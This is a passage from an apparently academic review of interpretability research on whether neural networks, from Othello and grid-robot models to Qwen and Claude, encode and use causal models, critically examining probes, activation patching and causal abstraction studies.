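Jin and Rinard's data describe a robot on an 8 × 8 grid that obeys five commands: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick up a marker. They trained a network with 350 million weights on a million examples. Each example shows the starting grid, the final grid and the 6 to 10 commands that lead from one to the other, but not the grids in between. The trained network wrote a correct list of commands for 92.4% of new pairs of grids. Tracking the robot between the starting and final grids would help with this task, so they trained probes to read the robot's position, its direction and whether it faces a rock.

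They then assigned false meanings to three of the commands: "turn right" turns the robot left, "turn left" moves it forward, and "move" turns it right. They worked out where the robot would have been under these meanings and trained new probes to read those positions from the same network's unchanged activations.

If the probe computes the positions from a record of the commands, it should do equally well under the true rules and the false ones, because the false rules are no harder. If the true positions are easier to read from the network, the network must have learned something about what the commands do.

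For positions after 6 to 10 commands, a probe with one hidden layer was about 48% accurate under the true rules and 36% under the false ones. The 12-point difference estimates how much worse the probe would do on a network that had learned the false rules. It is clearly above zero, so the network encodes something about the robot's true path. But a researcher who looked only at the 48% would greatly overestimate the network's contribution.

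Accuracy under the true rules was higher, at about 52%, for positions after fewer than 6 or more than 10 commands, which never appear in the training examples. But the difference was only 4 points, so this result is weaker evidence about the network.

The choice of false rules also matters. When Jin and Rinard swapped only "turn left" and "turn right", the difference disappeared. They explain that this swap usually just mirrors the robot's path, so the false positions are very similar to the true ones. Under their theorem, one positive result shows that the network has learned the hidden variables, but a negative result doesn't show that it hasn't.

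The method is also hard to apply to ordinary writing, because researchers have to know how the text would have differed under other rules. They can easily work this out for robot commands with exact definitions, but nobody knows what medical writing would look like if fevers attracted mosquitoes.

### Graphs from attention

Researchers use probes to look for variables, but a causal model also needs arrows that show which variables affect which. Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, looked for these arrows in attention, the part of a transformer through which earlier tokens influence later ones. For each token, attention computes weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes.

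Rohekar and colleagues treat the weights in the last attention layer as if they came from an SCM in which every effect is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise. They take each attention weight to be one token's total influence on another, which in such an SCM is the sum of its influences along all the paths between them. They use these weights to calculate how strongly the tokens should be correlated, then test which tokens are independent of each other once the values of certain others are known. Finally, they use a standard algorithm to infer a causal graph for the one input sequence from the test results.

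In one example Othello game, Black's first move flips a tile, and this makes Black's second move possible. White's reply in between doesn't depend on Black's first move. The inferred graph has an arrow from Black's first move to Black's second but none to White's reply, so it matches what happened on the board.

For a larger test, the researchers used an Othello network trained on about 132,000 real games and a chess network trained on about 2.9 million. Both had to continue games made up of random legal moves, which differ from the games people play to win. They computed a confidence score that is high when the statistical tests clearly separate dependent from independent moves. In both games, the networks predicted legal moves more often when this score was high.

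The Othello network predicted a legal move 95% of the time on average, but 88% after 15 moves. For games of 15 to 22 moves, the score was reliably higher when the predicted move was legal. A score based only on raw attention weights, without the tests that hold other moves constant, showed a reliable difference at only one game length.

This correlation may have a simpler explanation, since a familiar-looking game could lead to both clearer attention patterns and better predictions. Rohekar and colleagues also removed attention heads, which are separate attention computations that run in parallel. Removing heads with high confidence scores hurt the model's ability to produce legal moves more than removing heads with low scores did, but the high-scoring heads could matter for a reason other than the graph.

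It is also unclear what the graph represents. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, distinguish within-model causality (how parts of the network influence each other) from behind-data causality (processes in the outside world that the network represents). They argue that earlier studies of attention conflated the two because they used data in which a token depended directly on another token at a fixed distance. An attention pattern that followed these positions would match the true process by design. The dependencies in Othello are more complicated, but Rohekar and colleagues' main tests compare the confidence score with legal moves and don't check the inferred graphs against what made each move possible.

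### Evidence about a hidden cause

Mohammadpour and Franke designed their own data to separate these two types of causality. Each training example consists of three letters, which stand for the values of a cause X and its two effects, Y1 and Y2. Each variable is either on or off. X is on half the time, and each effect matches X with probability p. There are three such systems, with p set to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and each has its own six letters. Each example's letters are in random order, so a letter's position doesn't reveal whether it stands for the cause or an effect.

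For one of the systems, the researchers never trained the network to predict the cause from both effects. They wanted to know whether it would still combine the two pieces of evidence, as it had learned to do in the other systems. With p = 0.8, an effect that is on makes the odds 4 to 1 that X is on. If both effects are on, the odds multiply to 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. If one is on and the other off, the two pieces of evidence cancel and the probability is 0.5.

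The 45 trained networks had just 4,051 weights each. A look-up table of the trained cases would have had no entry for the untrained combinations. On these combinations, the networks' average error in predicting probabilities was about ten times as large as elsewhere, but their predictions were still far better than a random baseline.

The activations had a matching structure. The lists of numbers that the network first assigns to the letters separated causes from effects and "on" from "off". The numbers for an effect's two values were also further apart in systems with a higher p, where that effect is better evidence. Later in the network, one direction in the activations tracked which value of X the evidence favoured. Mohammadpour and Franke report that editing the activations changed the network's predictions as the rules of probability require.

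This is strong evidence that the networks encode and use a variable that plays the role of X. It isn't evidence about the direction of the arrows, because a chain in which Y1 influences X and X influences Y2 would generate the same letters with the same frequencies. The data contain no interventions, so the networks had no way to learn that X causes Y1 rather than the reverse. Mohammadpour and Franke stress the general limits on what such data can reveal about causes.

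### 59,049 causal models

In *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025) wanted to test Pearl's claim that networks trained to predict passively observed data can only learn associations, even when those data describe interventions. They therefore included interventions in their training data.

Each of their SCMs has four variables, V1 to V4, and a variable can only depend on those with lower numbers:

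Vj = wjj + Σ wij·Vi + Uj, summed over all i < j

The coefficient wij is the effect of Vi on Vj, wjj is a constant, and Uj is a small amount of random noise. The six possible arrows and four constants give ten coefficients, each of which is −1, 0 or 1. Butkus and Kriegeskorte used all 3¹⁰ = 59,049 of the resulting SCMs.

They wrote about these SCMs in a simple artificial language. Every string starts with a label for its type and an arbitrary four-letter code for one SCM. A "data" string gives the values of the four variables after up to two interventions. Because of the noise, a single data string gives only rough information about the coefficients. An "inference" string lists one or two observations and up to two interventions, followed by the correct counterfactual average and standard deviation for each variable.

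Suppose V1 has no causes and V2 equals V1 plus noise. Someone observes V1 = 0.5 and V2 = 0.8, so the noise in V2 was 0.3. If V1 had been 2.0, V2 would have been 2.3. If someone sets V1 to 2.0 in a new case with no observations, the best prediction for V2 is 2.0. To answer the counterfactual question, the network has to work out the noise from the observations and add it to the new value of V1.

The network was a transformer with 12 layers. It trained for 300 rounds on about 1.2 million strings per round. For 1,000 randomly chosen SCMs it saw only data strings, never a counterfactual question or answer. Butkus and Kriegeskorte then asked it counterfactual questions about these SCMs as well as the others, and compared its errors with those of a baseline that always gives the average answer:

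| SCMs | Error in the predicted average, baseline | Error in the predicted average, network |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on both types of string | 2.340 | 0.017 |
| Trained on data strings only | 2.237 | 0.016 |

The strings give numbers to only one decimal place, so an average error of 0.016 means that most answers were exactly right. The network also did no worse on the 1,000 SCMs for which it had never seen a counterfactual, so it can't have memorised those answers. It must have learned something about each SCM from the noisy results of interventions, and combined this with a method for answering counterfactual questions that it had learned from other SCMs.

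The task was easier than it sounds because the noise, whose role affects counterfactuals, enters every SCM in the same way. The network could learn the consequences for counterfactuals from the inference strings for the other 58,049 SCMs. For each of the 1,000 held-out SCMs, it only had to learn ten coefficients, each with three possible values.

#### Reading the coefficients

Butkus and Kriegeskorte then trained linear probes to predict an SCM's coefficients from the network's activations at the last letter of the SCM's code, before any question appeared in the input. They trained the probes on 57,049 SCMs and tested them on 1,000 others. All of these came from the group with both types of string, so the test did not include SCMs that appeared in the network's training data only in data strings. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

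| Coefficient | Layer 3 (%) | Layer 5 (%) | Layer 7 (%) | Layer 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant for V1 | 49 | 95 | 100 | 98 |
| Constant for V2 | 39 | 52 | 70 | 65 |
| Constant for V3 | 34 | 44 | 56 | 47 |
| Constant for V4 | 34 | 42 | 50 | 46 |
| V1 → V2 | 40 | 60 | 76 | 73 |
| V1 → V3 | 36 | 42 | 59 | 67 |
| V1 → V4 | 35 | 38 | 45 | 65 |
| V2 → V3 | 37 | 58 | 77 | 71 |
| V2 → V4 | 34 | 44 | 60 | 65 |
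| V3 → V4 | 38 | 58 | 69 | 68 |

In the first two layers, the probes did little better than guessing. This makes sense, because the codes are arbitrary and the network has to look up what each one stands for. By the middle layers, the probes could decode every coefficient to some extent, but only the constant for V1 almost perfectly.

The network's counterfactual answers were nearly always correct, but the linear probes were much less accurate. Even at layer 10, where the probes were most accurate on average, they got only about 68% of the six arrows right. If their mistakes were independent, they would get all six right for only about one SCM in ten. The network must therefore have had more accurate information than the probes could find at that position.

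The network may store the information in a different form. Without interventions, the average value of V1 equals its constant, while the average of V4 depends on nearly all the coefficients. If the network stored averages instead of constants, a linear probe would read the constant for V1 easily and the constant for V4 badly, which is the pattern in the table. The network may also do part of the computation only after it has processed the question. A probe may fail only because the researchers chose the wrong variables, as with the colours in Othello.

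#### Changing one arrow

To test whether the network uses the coefficients, Butkus and Kriegeskorte changed one of them in its activations. They chose an SCM in which V1 has no direct effect on V2, and a question in which V1 is observed to be −0.8, V4 is observed to be −0.3 and V3 is set to 0.9. Then they adjusted the layer 3 activations in small steps until the probe read the V1 → V2 coefficient as 1 instead of 0.

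The correct answers for V1 and V3 stay the same after this change, because one has been observed and the other set, but the answer for V2 can change. After the edit, the network's predictions matched the correct ones for an SCM with the extra arrow. The researchers changed a relation between two variables, not just the value of one, and the network answered as if that relation held, which is the type of evidence the use claim needs.

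But this is one edit, in one SCM, with one question, so it shows that such an edit can work but not how often. The choice of layer is also puzzling, because at layer 3 the probe read this coefficient correctly only 40% of the time. The probe may have found a faint signal that later layers strengthen, or this case may have worked unusually well, which could be why it became the illustration.

In a convincing test, researchers would edit each of the ten coefficients in many SCMs and ask several questions after each edit. They would also check that the other nine coefficients keep their values and that random edits of the same size don't have the same effect.

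The abstract of a longer version of the paper, from the NeurIPS 2025 conference, also describes the edits as having ["predictable effects"](#) on the output.

Butkus and Kriegeskorte conclude there that statistical prediction "may be sufficient" for causal models to emerge inside a network. In a thread about the longer version, Butkus (2025) mentions nonlinear probes and more quantitative results for the edits. Butkus leaves open whether the findings extend to real language models or more complex causal structures.

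Ordinary next-token training doesn't always have this result. *CausalNTP* (2026) studies networks that learn from lists of variables and their values, with causes listed before effects or in some other order. It shows, in theory and in experiments, that neither order is enough to make a network learn causal predictors, which rely only on a variable's direct causes. Training on either order does harm when the network is later used with a different one. The paper proposes an additional training objective and proves that the simplest network that satisfies it uses only the direct causes.

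### Correct turns on an impossible map

A network can also predict almost perfectly without a coherent model of what it predicts. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in New York City. Each sequence gives a starting point, a destination and the turns in between. They trained some networks on the shortest routes and others on random ones. Nearly 100% of the turns the networks predicted were legal.

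The researchers then tested whether the predictions fitted a single map. If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both. If the routes end at different intersections, it should accept some continuations after one that it rejects after the other. The networks trained on shortest routes often failed both tests. When the researchers drew the street map that best fitted such a network's predictions, the map included streets that don't exist, some of which would have to pass over other streets.

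These errors hardly matter on ordinary journeys, but they do matter on detours. When the researchers forced detours by replacing about 1% of the network's chosen turns with other legal ones, the share of valid journeys fell from nearly 100% to about two thirds for the network trained on shortest routes. The share fell much less for networks trained on random routes, probably because their training data included many more of the turns that a detour requires.

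Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in Othello. A network trained on random legal games did well on their tests of coherence, while one trained on championship games did badly. So the evidence for an encoded board is strongest for networks trained on a wide range of positions. Large language models learn from what people chose to write, which is less varied than random play in some ways and far more varied in others.

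Vafa and other colleagues later trained a transformer on planetary orbits in simulated solar systems, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). The transformer predicted the planets' future positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.99. They then trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on a planet. A network that had already learned Newton's law should learn this easily, since the law determines the force from the masses and the distance.

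The network's force predictions were poor. The researchers also used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. The formulas it found for the network's predicted forces looked nothing like Newton's law and differed between samples of solar systems. The network could probably predict orbits without forces, because a planet's past positions largely determine the ellipse it will follow. It was more like the orrery in Mitchell's solar system examples than the simulator that includes gravity.

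One could object that the further training was at fault, and that the activations did encode the law, but in a form the new task didn't use. That is possible, but anyone who argues this would have to find the law there. Until someone does, the accurate orbits support only the claim that the network's predictions match what the law would predict, and only for the questions it trained on.

The same study also trained Othello networks further to output the whole board. They sometimes gave the wrong colours for several squares but still produced a board that allowed exactly the right next moves. A network that only has to predict a legal move does not need to distinguish such a board from the real one. Linear probes can read nearly every square from a network trained on the same game. A network's activations can therefore contain the details of the board even when it generalises mainly from which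 moves are legal as it learns a new task.

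## Looking inside language models while they answer vignettes

A vignette's causal structure is explicit, unlike that of most training text. A researcher who gives a language model the Ling fever story therefore knows which variables and causal links the answer should depend on, and can look for them in the model's activations as it answers.

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, looked inside models as they answered 80 anti-commonsense items from CLadder, the benchmark that generates each question from an SCM. In such an item, smoking might prevent lung cancer. They tested nine open models (their summary says eight): seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion weights, plus Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. In every model, a probe recovered the answer supported by the story, with accuracy of about 97% or higher. The models' own "yes" or "no" was right only 35% to 53% of the time. Ding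 and Zhang conclude that a network can encode the right causal direction and still fail to express it. If so, a network may answer a vignette wrongly despite having the relevant knowledge.

### What the probe learned to read

Ding and Zhang paired each question with a version that swaps the cause and the effect, so one asks whether smoking causes cancer and the other whether cancer causes smoking. They trained a linear probe only on commonsense items, then applied it unchanged to the anti-commonsense ones. The probe's input was the activations at the last token of the prompt, from which the model also produces its "yes" or "no".

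Several checks make it unlikely that the probe succeeded through luck or flexibility alone. Its accuracy was still at least 0.92 at two layers that the researchers chose in advance. When they replaced the real label for each pair of variables with an arbitrary one, probes averaged only 0.64 to 0.69. They also applied the model's final step, which turns activations into words, to the earlier layers. This recovered the right answer only 50% to 58% of the time, so the information wasn't yet in the form of a "yes" or "no". The gap was just as large in a version of Qwen that hadn't been trained to follow instructions.

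But the two accuracies measure different things. The probe had to distinguish each question from its swapped version, which takes 160 prompts. The reported figures fit that number, since 0.969 is 155 out of 160 and no whole number out of 80 gives it. The yes/no accuracy covers only the 80 original questions, and the correct answer to slightly more than half of them is "no". The probe could therefore succeed by detecting which variable is presented as the cause, even if it didn't detect whether the answer is "yes". Ding and Zhang acknowledge that their label is partly confounded with the format of the question.

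The models don't seem to be falling back on common sense, either. The right answer to every one of these items contradicts common sense, so a model that relied on it would get nearly all of them wrong, but these models got only about half wrong. Qwen2.5-1.5B and DeepSeek answered "yes" to all 80 questions and scored 0.475, the share of questions for which "yes" is right. Qwen2.5-7B got only 54% of the *commonsense* items right. Much of the gap may come from answers that hardly depend on the item.

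To separate causal direction from wording, Ding and Zhang wrote six more sets of 24 items. In some, A causes B directly. In others, A and B share a cause or merely occur together, or the text uses the word "causes" but gives evidence against a causal link. Two of the sets report identical frequencies and differ only in what happens after an intervention. On Qwen2.5-14B, the probe classified every item correctly, and the model also answered every item correctly. These results are good evidence that the network distinguishes a direct cause from a mere association. Because the answers were as accurate as the probe, the results provide no evidence that the network represents causal information that it fails to express in its answers.

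When the researchers left the two sets with identical frequencies out of the probe's training, the gap reversed. On the items in which A causes B, the probe's accuracy fell to 0.083, while the model still answered them all correctly. The answers evidently depended on something other than the direction this probe had learned.

The probes also depended on phrasing. Ding and Zhang tried five phrasings of the anti-commonsense items, including a passive one and a Chinese one. When they trained a separate probe for each phrasing, every probe was at least 96% accurate. Probes trained on one phrasing and tested on another averaged 0.672, and the probe for the passive version did no better than chance on the original. Transfer to CounterBench, a benchmark with nonsense names, was much better at layer 24 (0.84 to 0.91) than at layer 16 (0.51 to 0.61), but they picked layer 24 after seeing the results.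 These experiments don't establish that the network encodes causal direction in one general form. It still might, and a probe could miss that form if its training items also differed in some more superficial way.

### Erasing, pushing and replacing

Ding and Zhang then tested whether Qwen2.5-7B *uses* the encoded direction. For 30 pairs of prompts, they measured how much the model's next-word probabilities differed between a question and its swapped version, using KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. Erasing the causal direction from the activations at layer 27 reduced the difference by 96%. Erasing a direction derived from nonsense items reduced it by 32%, and erasing a random direction had almost no effect.

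This is weaker evidence of use than it seems. The researchers found the direction by comparing the activations for questions and their swapped versions, so it captures whatever differs most between the two. Layer 27 is also the network's last layer, followed only by the conversion into word probabilities. Erasing the largest difference there should make the outputs more alike, whatever that difference is about. The researchers also tried LEACE, which removes all the information a linear probe could use to predict the label. It reduced the difference in outputs by only 22%, which suggests that most of the 96% reduction had little to do with the label.

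Next, the researchers pushed the activations along the causal direction, up to and beyond the values typical of commonsense items. The model's accuracy on the anti-commonsense items started at 0.50 and stayed between 0.49 and 0.51. With 80 items, the test could have missed a change of less than about ten percentage points, so they treat the result as inconclusive.

Finally, they took 42 items that the model had got wrong and replaced the last token's entire state at layer 27 with the last token's state from a commonsense item that the model had got right. In 40 of the 42 cases, the two items had the same type of causal graph. After the replacement, the model answered 24 of the 42 items correctly (0.571), compared with 13 (0.310) when the state came from a random item.

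Ding and Zhang take this as evidence that the right internal state is enough to correct the answer. But after the last layer, the model computes its next word from that state alone, so replacing it makes the model give the other item's "yes" or "no". That answer is correct whenever the two items have the same correct answer. The same result would occur if the activations contained nothing about causes except a finished answer. A patch at an earlier layer, where the network still has to combine the new information with the original story, would be a much better test.

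### Choosing between two arrows

The models did far better when Ding and Zhang asked them to choose between two arrows, one pointing from cause to effect and the other from effect to cause. Qwen2.5-7B chose correctly 99% of the time, but was right only 26% of the time when asked whether one variable caused the other. Qwen2.5-72B chose the right arrow every time.

However, the correct arrow was always option A, so a model that always chose A would have got a perfect score. A simple preference for A can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-7B chose A only 38% of the time when the options were "A. Yes" and "B. No", and A was always correct there too. But the researchers would have to swap the options to find out how much the preference contributed.

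The two questions also differ in meaning. If a story states that smoking prevents lung cancer, the arrow runs from smoking to cancer, but "no" is a sensible answer to "Does smoking cause lung cancer?" This may explain another result. Ding and Zhang turned Qwen2.5-7B's own correct choice of arrow into a sentence, gave it back to the model and asked the yes/no question again. The model still answered "yes" to only 11% of the items. The prompt already stated the arrow, so the obstacle was probably the question rather than a lack of information.

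Of the three claims, only the encoding claim is supported, and only in a narrow form. A probe can identify from a model's activations which variable a question treats as the cause, at least in the phrasing the probe was trained on. In the controlled items, it can also distinguish direct causes from other associations. The use claim lacks support because neither the erasure nor the patching shows that the models compute their answers from this information. The original yes/no answers don't support even an as-if claim.

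### Causal abstraction, step by step

To support a use claim, a researcher needs a hypothesis about the whole route from the prompt to the answer. Causal abstraction is a method for testing such a hypothesis:

1. Propose an algorithm that solves the task, written as a causal model with variables between the input and the output.
2. Align each of these variables with some part of the network's activations.
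3. Patch the activations for one variable from one prompt's run (the source) into another's (the base). This is an interchange intervention.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm and check whether the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps for which the network responds as the algorithm does.

For the Ling fever story, one candidate algorithm has two variables between the prompt and the answer: whether the visitor has the fever, and whether a Reb bite is present. It calculates the probability of a Mar bite from these. Suppose the base story has a visitor with the fever and no Reb bite, so the answer is 1.00. The source story has a visitor with a Reb bite but no fever, so the answer is 0.17. The effect of copying some activations from the source run into the base run depends on what they encode:

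| What the copied activations encode | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| Whether there is a Reb bite | 0.55 |
| Whether there is a fever | 0.17 |
| The finished answer | 0.17 |
| Nothing that affects the answer | 1.00 |

The 0.55 is the most informative result because it is not the answer to either story. The network can reach it only by combining the Reb bite from one story with the fever from the other, which happens if the copied activations encode the fever. If they encode the finished answer, the result is 1.00. Copying in the opposite direction also separates the two rows, with 0.17.

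A network could pass all these tests without representing any causal arrows. The candidate algorithm computes a conclusion from evidence, whereas the collider's arrows run from the bites to the fever. The swaps would have the same effect on a short table that lists an answer for each combination of fever and Reb bite.

The twin story, in which the fever comes first and attracts both types of mosquito, allows a stricter test. The algorithm would need another variable to record which of the two structures the story describes. A researcher could copy this variable's activations from the twin into the original. If the network uses the structure, learning about a Reb bite should then stop affecting its estimate for a Mar bite, although the text still says that bites cause the fever. Butkus and Kriegeskorte's edit of a single arrow was a test of this type, in a network trained on artificial data.

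### Four ways to check a price

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, were among the first to use causal abstraction on a general-purpose language model. They studied Alpaca, a long-outdated model with 7 billion weights. They told Alpaca to say "yes" only if an item cost between two amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and then gave it a price. Alpaca was right about 85% of the time.

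They considered four algorithms:

- Check whether the price is above the lower limit, then work out the answer from this and the upper limit.
- Check the lower and upper limits separately, then answer "yes" if the price passes both checks.
- Find the midpoint of the range, then check whether the price is close enough to it.
- Store the range as a single unit, then check whether the price falls inside it.

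All four always give the right answer, so correct answers can't distinguish them, but interchange interventions can. Suppose the base price is $9.50 and the source price is $1.00, so the correct answer to both prompts is "no". If Alpaca checks the limits separately, copying the result of the upper-limit check from the source should change the base answer to "yes", because the price would then count as above the lower limit and below the upper one.

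Wu and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find the right activations. At each token, a layer of Alpaca holds 4,096 numbers, and a variable may be spread across many of them. The method learns a rotation that turns these numbers into an equal number of weighted sums, so that a few of the sums carry the variable. The researchers swapped only those sums and then reversed the rotation. They trained the rotation so that the network's outputs after a swap would match the proposed algorithm's as often as possible.

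The best agreement for the two algorithms that check the limits was at or above Alpaca's accuracy of 0.85. For the other two, it peaked at about 0.72, compared with about 0.60 for a random rotation. This is evidence that Alpaca compares the price with the limits and doesn't compute a midpoint. It doesn't show which of the first two algorithms is right, since the second is a more detailed version of the first.

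### Who believes what is in the cup

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used the same approach on short stories, which are much closer to vignettes. In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer, and then Carla fills another with coffee. The containers are opaque and neither character sees what the other does. The model has to say what Carla believes is in her own container, or answer "unknown" if asked what she believes is in Bob's. The researchers tested Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B, and analysed 80 cases that the model had answered correctly.

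Prakash and colleagues propose that the model keeps track of the story by order, marking each character, container and drink as the first or second of its type. It stores the marks for a character and a container together with the drink that belongs to them. When the question mentions Carla and her container, the model uses their marks to find that the answer is the second drink, then looks back at that drink to retrieve the word "coffee". They call each of these steps a lookback.

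To test this, they used a source story with the characters in the opposite order and different drinks, so that the answer was the first drink, "tea". They copied the state of the last token from the source run into the base run, one layer at a time. When they copied it at layer 56 of Llama-3-70B or later, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea", as it would if the network had already retrieved the word. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the answer changed to "beer". This is the answer to neither story, but it is the first drink in the base story, so the copied state must have contained "the first drink", which the network then looked up in the base story.

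In other stories, the text states whether one character can see what the other does. The researchers took the activations for a sentence saying that a character could see, and used them to replace the activations for a sentence saying that the character could *not*. This changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink, but only between layers 10 and 23. Replacing the activations for the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. Between layers 23 and 31, they had to replace both. They explain this by another lookback, in which the network holds two copies of the visibility information, one at the sentence and one at the question, and has to match them.

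This is much stronger evidence for a use claim than the patching in Causal Tongue-Tie, because the researchers predicted both an answer that neither story would normally produce and where in the network the effect should appear and disappear. The same kind of mechanism could track which mosquito bit the visitor in the Ling fever story.

But the network uses a record of who did what here, which is closer to a world model than to a causal model. Retrieving "a Reb bite is present" is only the first step in explaining away, and the remaining steps require more than looking up a stored fact. The stories about visibility come closest to testing a causal relation, since seeing an action leads to a belief about it. However, because these stories had only two characters, Prakash and colleagues couldn't determine exactly what information the visibility lookback retrieves.

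### Alignments that fit any algorithm

Causal abstraction depends on how a researcher aligns the algorithm with the activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that almost any algorithm can be aligned perfectly with almost any network if there is no limit on how complicated the alignment can be.

The theorem assumes that the network solves the task and that each layer preserves all the information about the input. It also assumes that changing the activations at any layer can produce any output, that the possible inputs can be listed one by one (as texts can), and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

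If a layer preserves the whole prompt, a complicated enough alignment function can calculate any variable from it, even one the network never calculates itself. After the researcher swaps that variable, the function turns the result back into activations, and it can produce whichever ones make the network give the predicted answer. The researcher then attributes to the network a calculation that the alignment function did.

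In the Ling fever story, a flexible alignment could find a Reb variable, a fever variable and a perfect collider in a network that only preserves the text. It could find the reversed model equally well.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that this can happen in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, the order of the names. With a flexible alignment, the interchange intervention accuracy was close to 100% even for language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task.

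One reply is to allow only linear alignments, such as the rotations in the Alpaca study. In Sutter and colleagues' own experiment, linear alignments fit almost perfectly only after the model was fully trained, and their fit improved roughly in step with the model's performance on the task. But this restriction would miss any variable that a network encodes non-linearly. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear encoding in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks do have them. However, researchers who mostly search with linear methods would be unlikely to find such a variable in a language model, and Sutter and colleagues cite several studies as strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly.

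Another reply is that an alignment should work on prompts it wasn't trained on. Sutter and colleagues point out that their proof relies on extreme overfitting and guarantees nothing about new inputs. But their flexible alignments also succeeded on test sentences kept out of training, so new sentences of the same type are not a hard enough test. An alignment for the Ling fever story should also work for stories about blown fuses, other phrasings and stories with three causes.

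Researchers can also run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If a collider fits the copy just as well, its fit to the trained network is not evidence of what that network has learned. This check resembles Jin and Rinard's use of false rules to measure a probe's own contribution.

The objection has less force against the belief-tracking study. Prakash and colleagues got the same results when they copied a token's entire state, which requires no learned alignment, so the "beer" answer can't have come from a flexible function. Copying the entire state is less precise because it moves everything at that position, not just one variable, but a well-chosen pair of stories can make up for that.

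### Information that doesn't reach the answer

Even if a network encodes a variable and uses it for some purpose, the variable may not affect what the model says. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers at Anthropic investigated which internal contents do affect what a model says. Most of their experiments were on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic introduced the work to a wider audience in July 2026 with *A global workspace in language models*.

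The researchers' main tool, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction in the activations for each word in the model's vocabulary. It starts from the derivative ∂h_final/∂h_layer, which measures how a small change to the activations at one layer affects the final layer, at the same token or a later one. They average this derivative over 1,000 prompts and work out which words the change makes more likely. Averaging picks out activations that make the model more likely to output a word in general, rather than in one context.

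One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. In a larger set of two-step questions, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5. They also took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer itself, so the "spider" direction wasn't just encoding the number 8.

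The researchers then compared these word directions with everything else the network encodes about the same concept. They built a probe for each unstated intermediate step, such as "China" in a question that only hints at the country, and split the probe into a part made up of word directions and a remainder. The word directions accounted for about 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping them changed the answer as predicted 61% of the time. Swapping the remainder changed it as predicted 28% of the time, and 6% when the researchers prevented the swap from affecting the word directions. Most of what a probe detects may therefore have little influence on the answer.

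A direction's influence on the model's output also depends on the task. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the "Spanish" direction for "French". The model then said French when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. It must have had information about the language that the swap didn't change, and it used that information to continue the passage but not to answer the questions.

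A gap like the one in Causal Tongue-Tie could arise if a network used causal direction to predict how a story continues, but its "yes" or "no" depended on something else. Hong and colleagues' surprisal measure might then reveal causal knowledge that questions miss. This is only a possibility, because the language experiment had nothing to do with causes, and Ding and Zhang's results can be explained without such a mechanism.

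The lens covers only words that are a single token. Invented names like "Reb" may not be, and no single word expresses a relation such as "either bite can cause the fever". The lens also worked less well in a broader test, in which the researchers swapped countries, months, animals and numbers in 16 types of question. The answer changed as predicted in 76 of 192 cases, or in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. A failed swap is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use a concept.

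Anthropic could run these experiments on Claude because it has access to the model's activations. Outsiders can run them only on models with published weights, such as Llama and Qwen. Size is less of an obstacle, since Prakash and colleagues studied the 405-billion-weight Llama through a shared service that runs such experiments remotely. But many of the best-known vignette results come from closed models. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the most consistent answers to the collider questions, and only Google can look at its activations. An outside researcher who wants to search for a collider inside a model would first have to find an open model that answers the eleven questions consistently, and then run the experiments on it.

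## Whether findings about internals change how vignette results should be read

Musker and Pavlick hesitated to infer what goes on inside GPT-4 from its answers about mops, pencils and whistles. But in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), the philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein note that other researchers have looked inside networks and found world models. They write in a footnote that, in light of this, even GPT-4's answers "can potentially be interpreted as revealing inner causal models".

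This is the reinterpretation argument. Written out with its premises, it runs as follows:

1. Some networks that learn by predicting sequences form world models and use them to produce their outputs.
2. Language models also learn by predicting sequences, and they answer some vignettes as a causal model would.
3. So an inner causal model probably produces those answers.

Goldstein and Levinstein write only "potentially", which is hard to dispute. The claim would matter more with "probably" instead, because many older, purely behavioural results would then count as evidence about what networks contain.

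### Why the argument is appealing

Reasoning like this often works. A doctor who sees a rash will take measles much more seriously during an outbreak than in a town that hasn't had a case for years. Likewise, if networks often form causal models, we should take that explanation more seriously when a language model gives the answers a causal model would give.

The findings also weaken the alternative explanation that a network trained to predict words can learn only which words tend to follow which. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, collect evidence against this view. One of their main examples is an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on modular addition, in which counting starts again from zero when a sum reaches a fixed number, as on a clock. If that number is 113, 55 + 71 makes 13.

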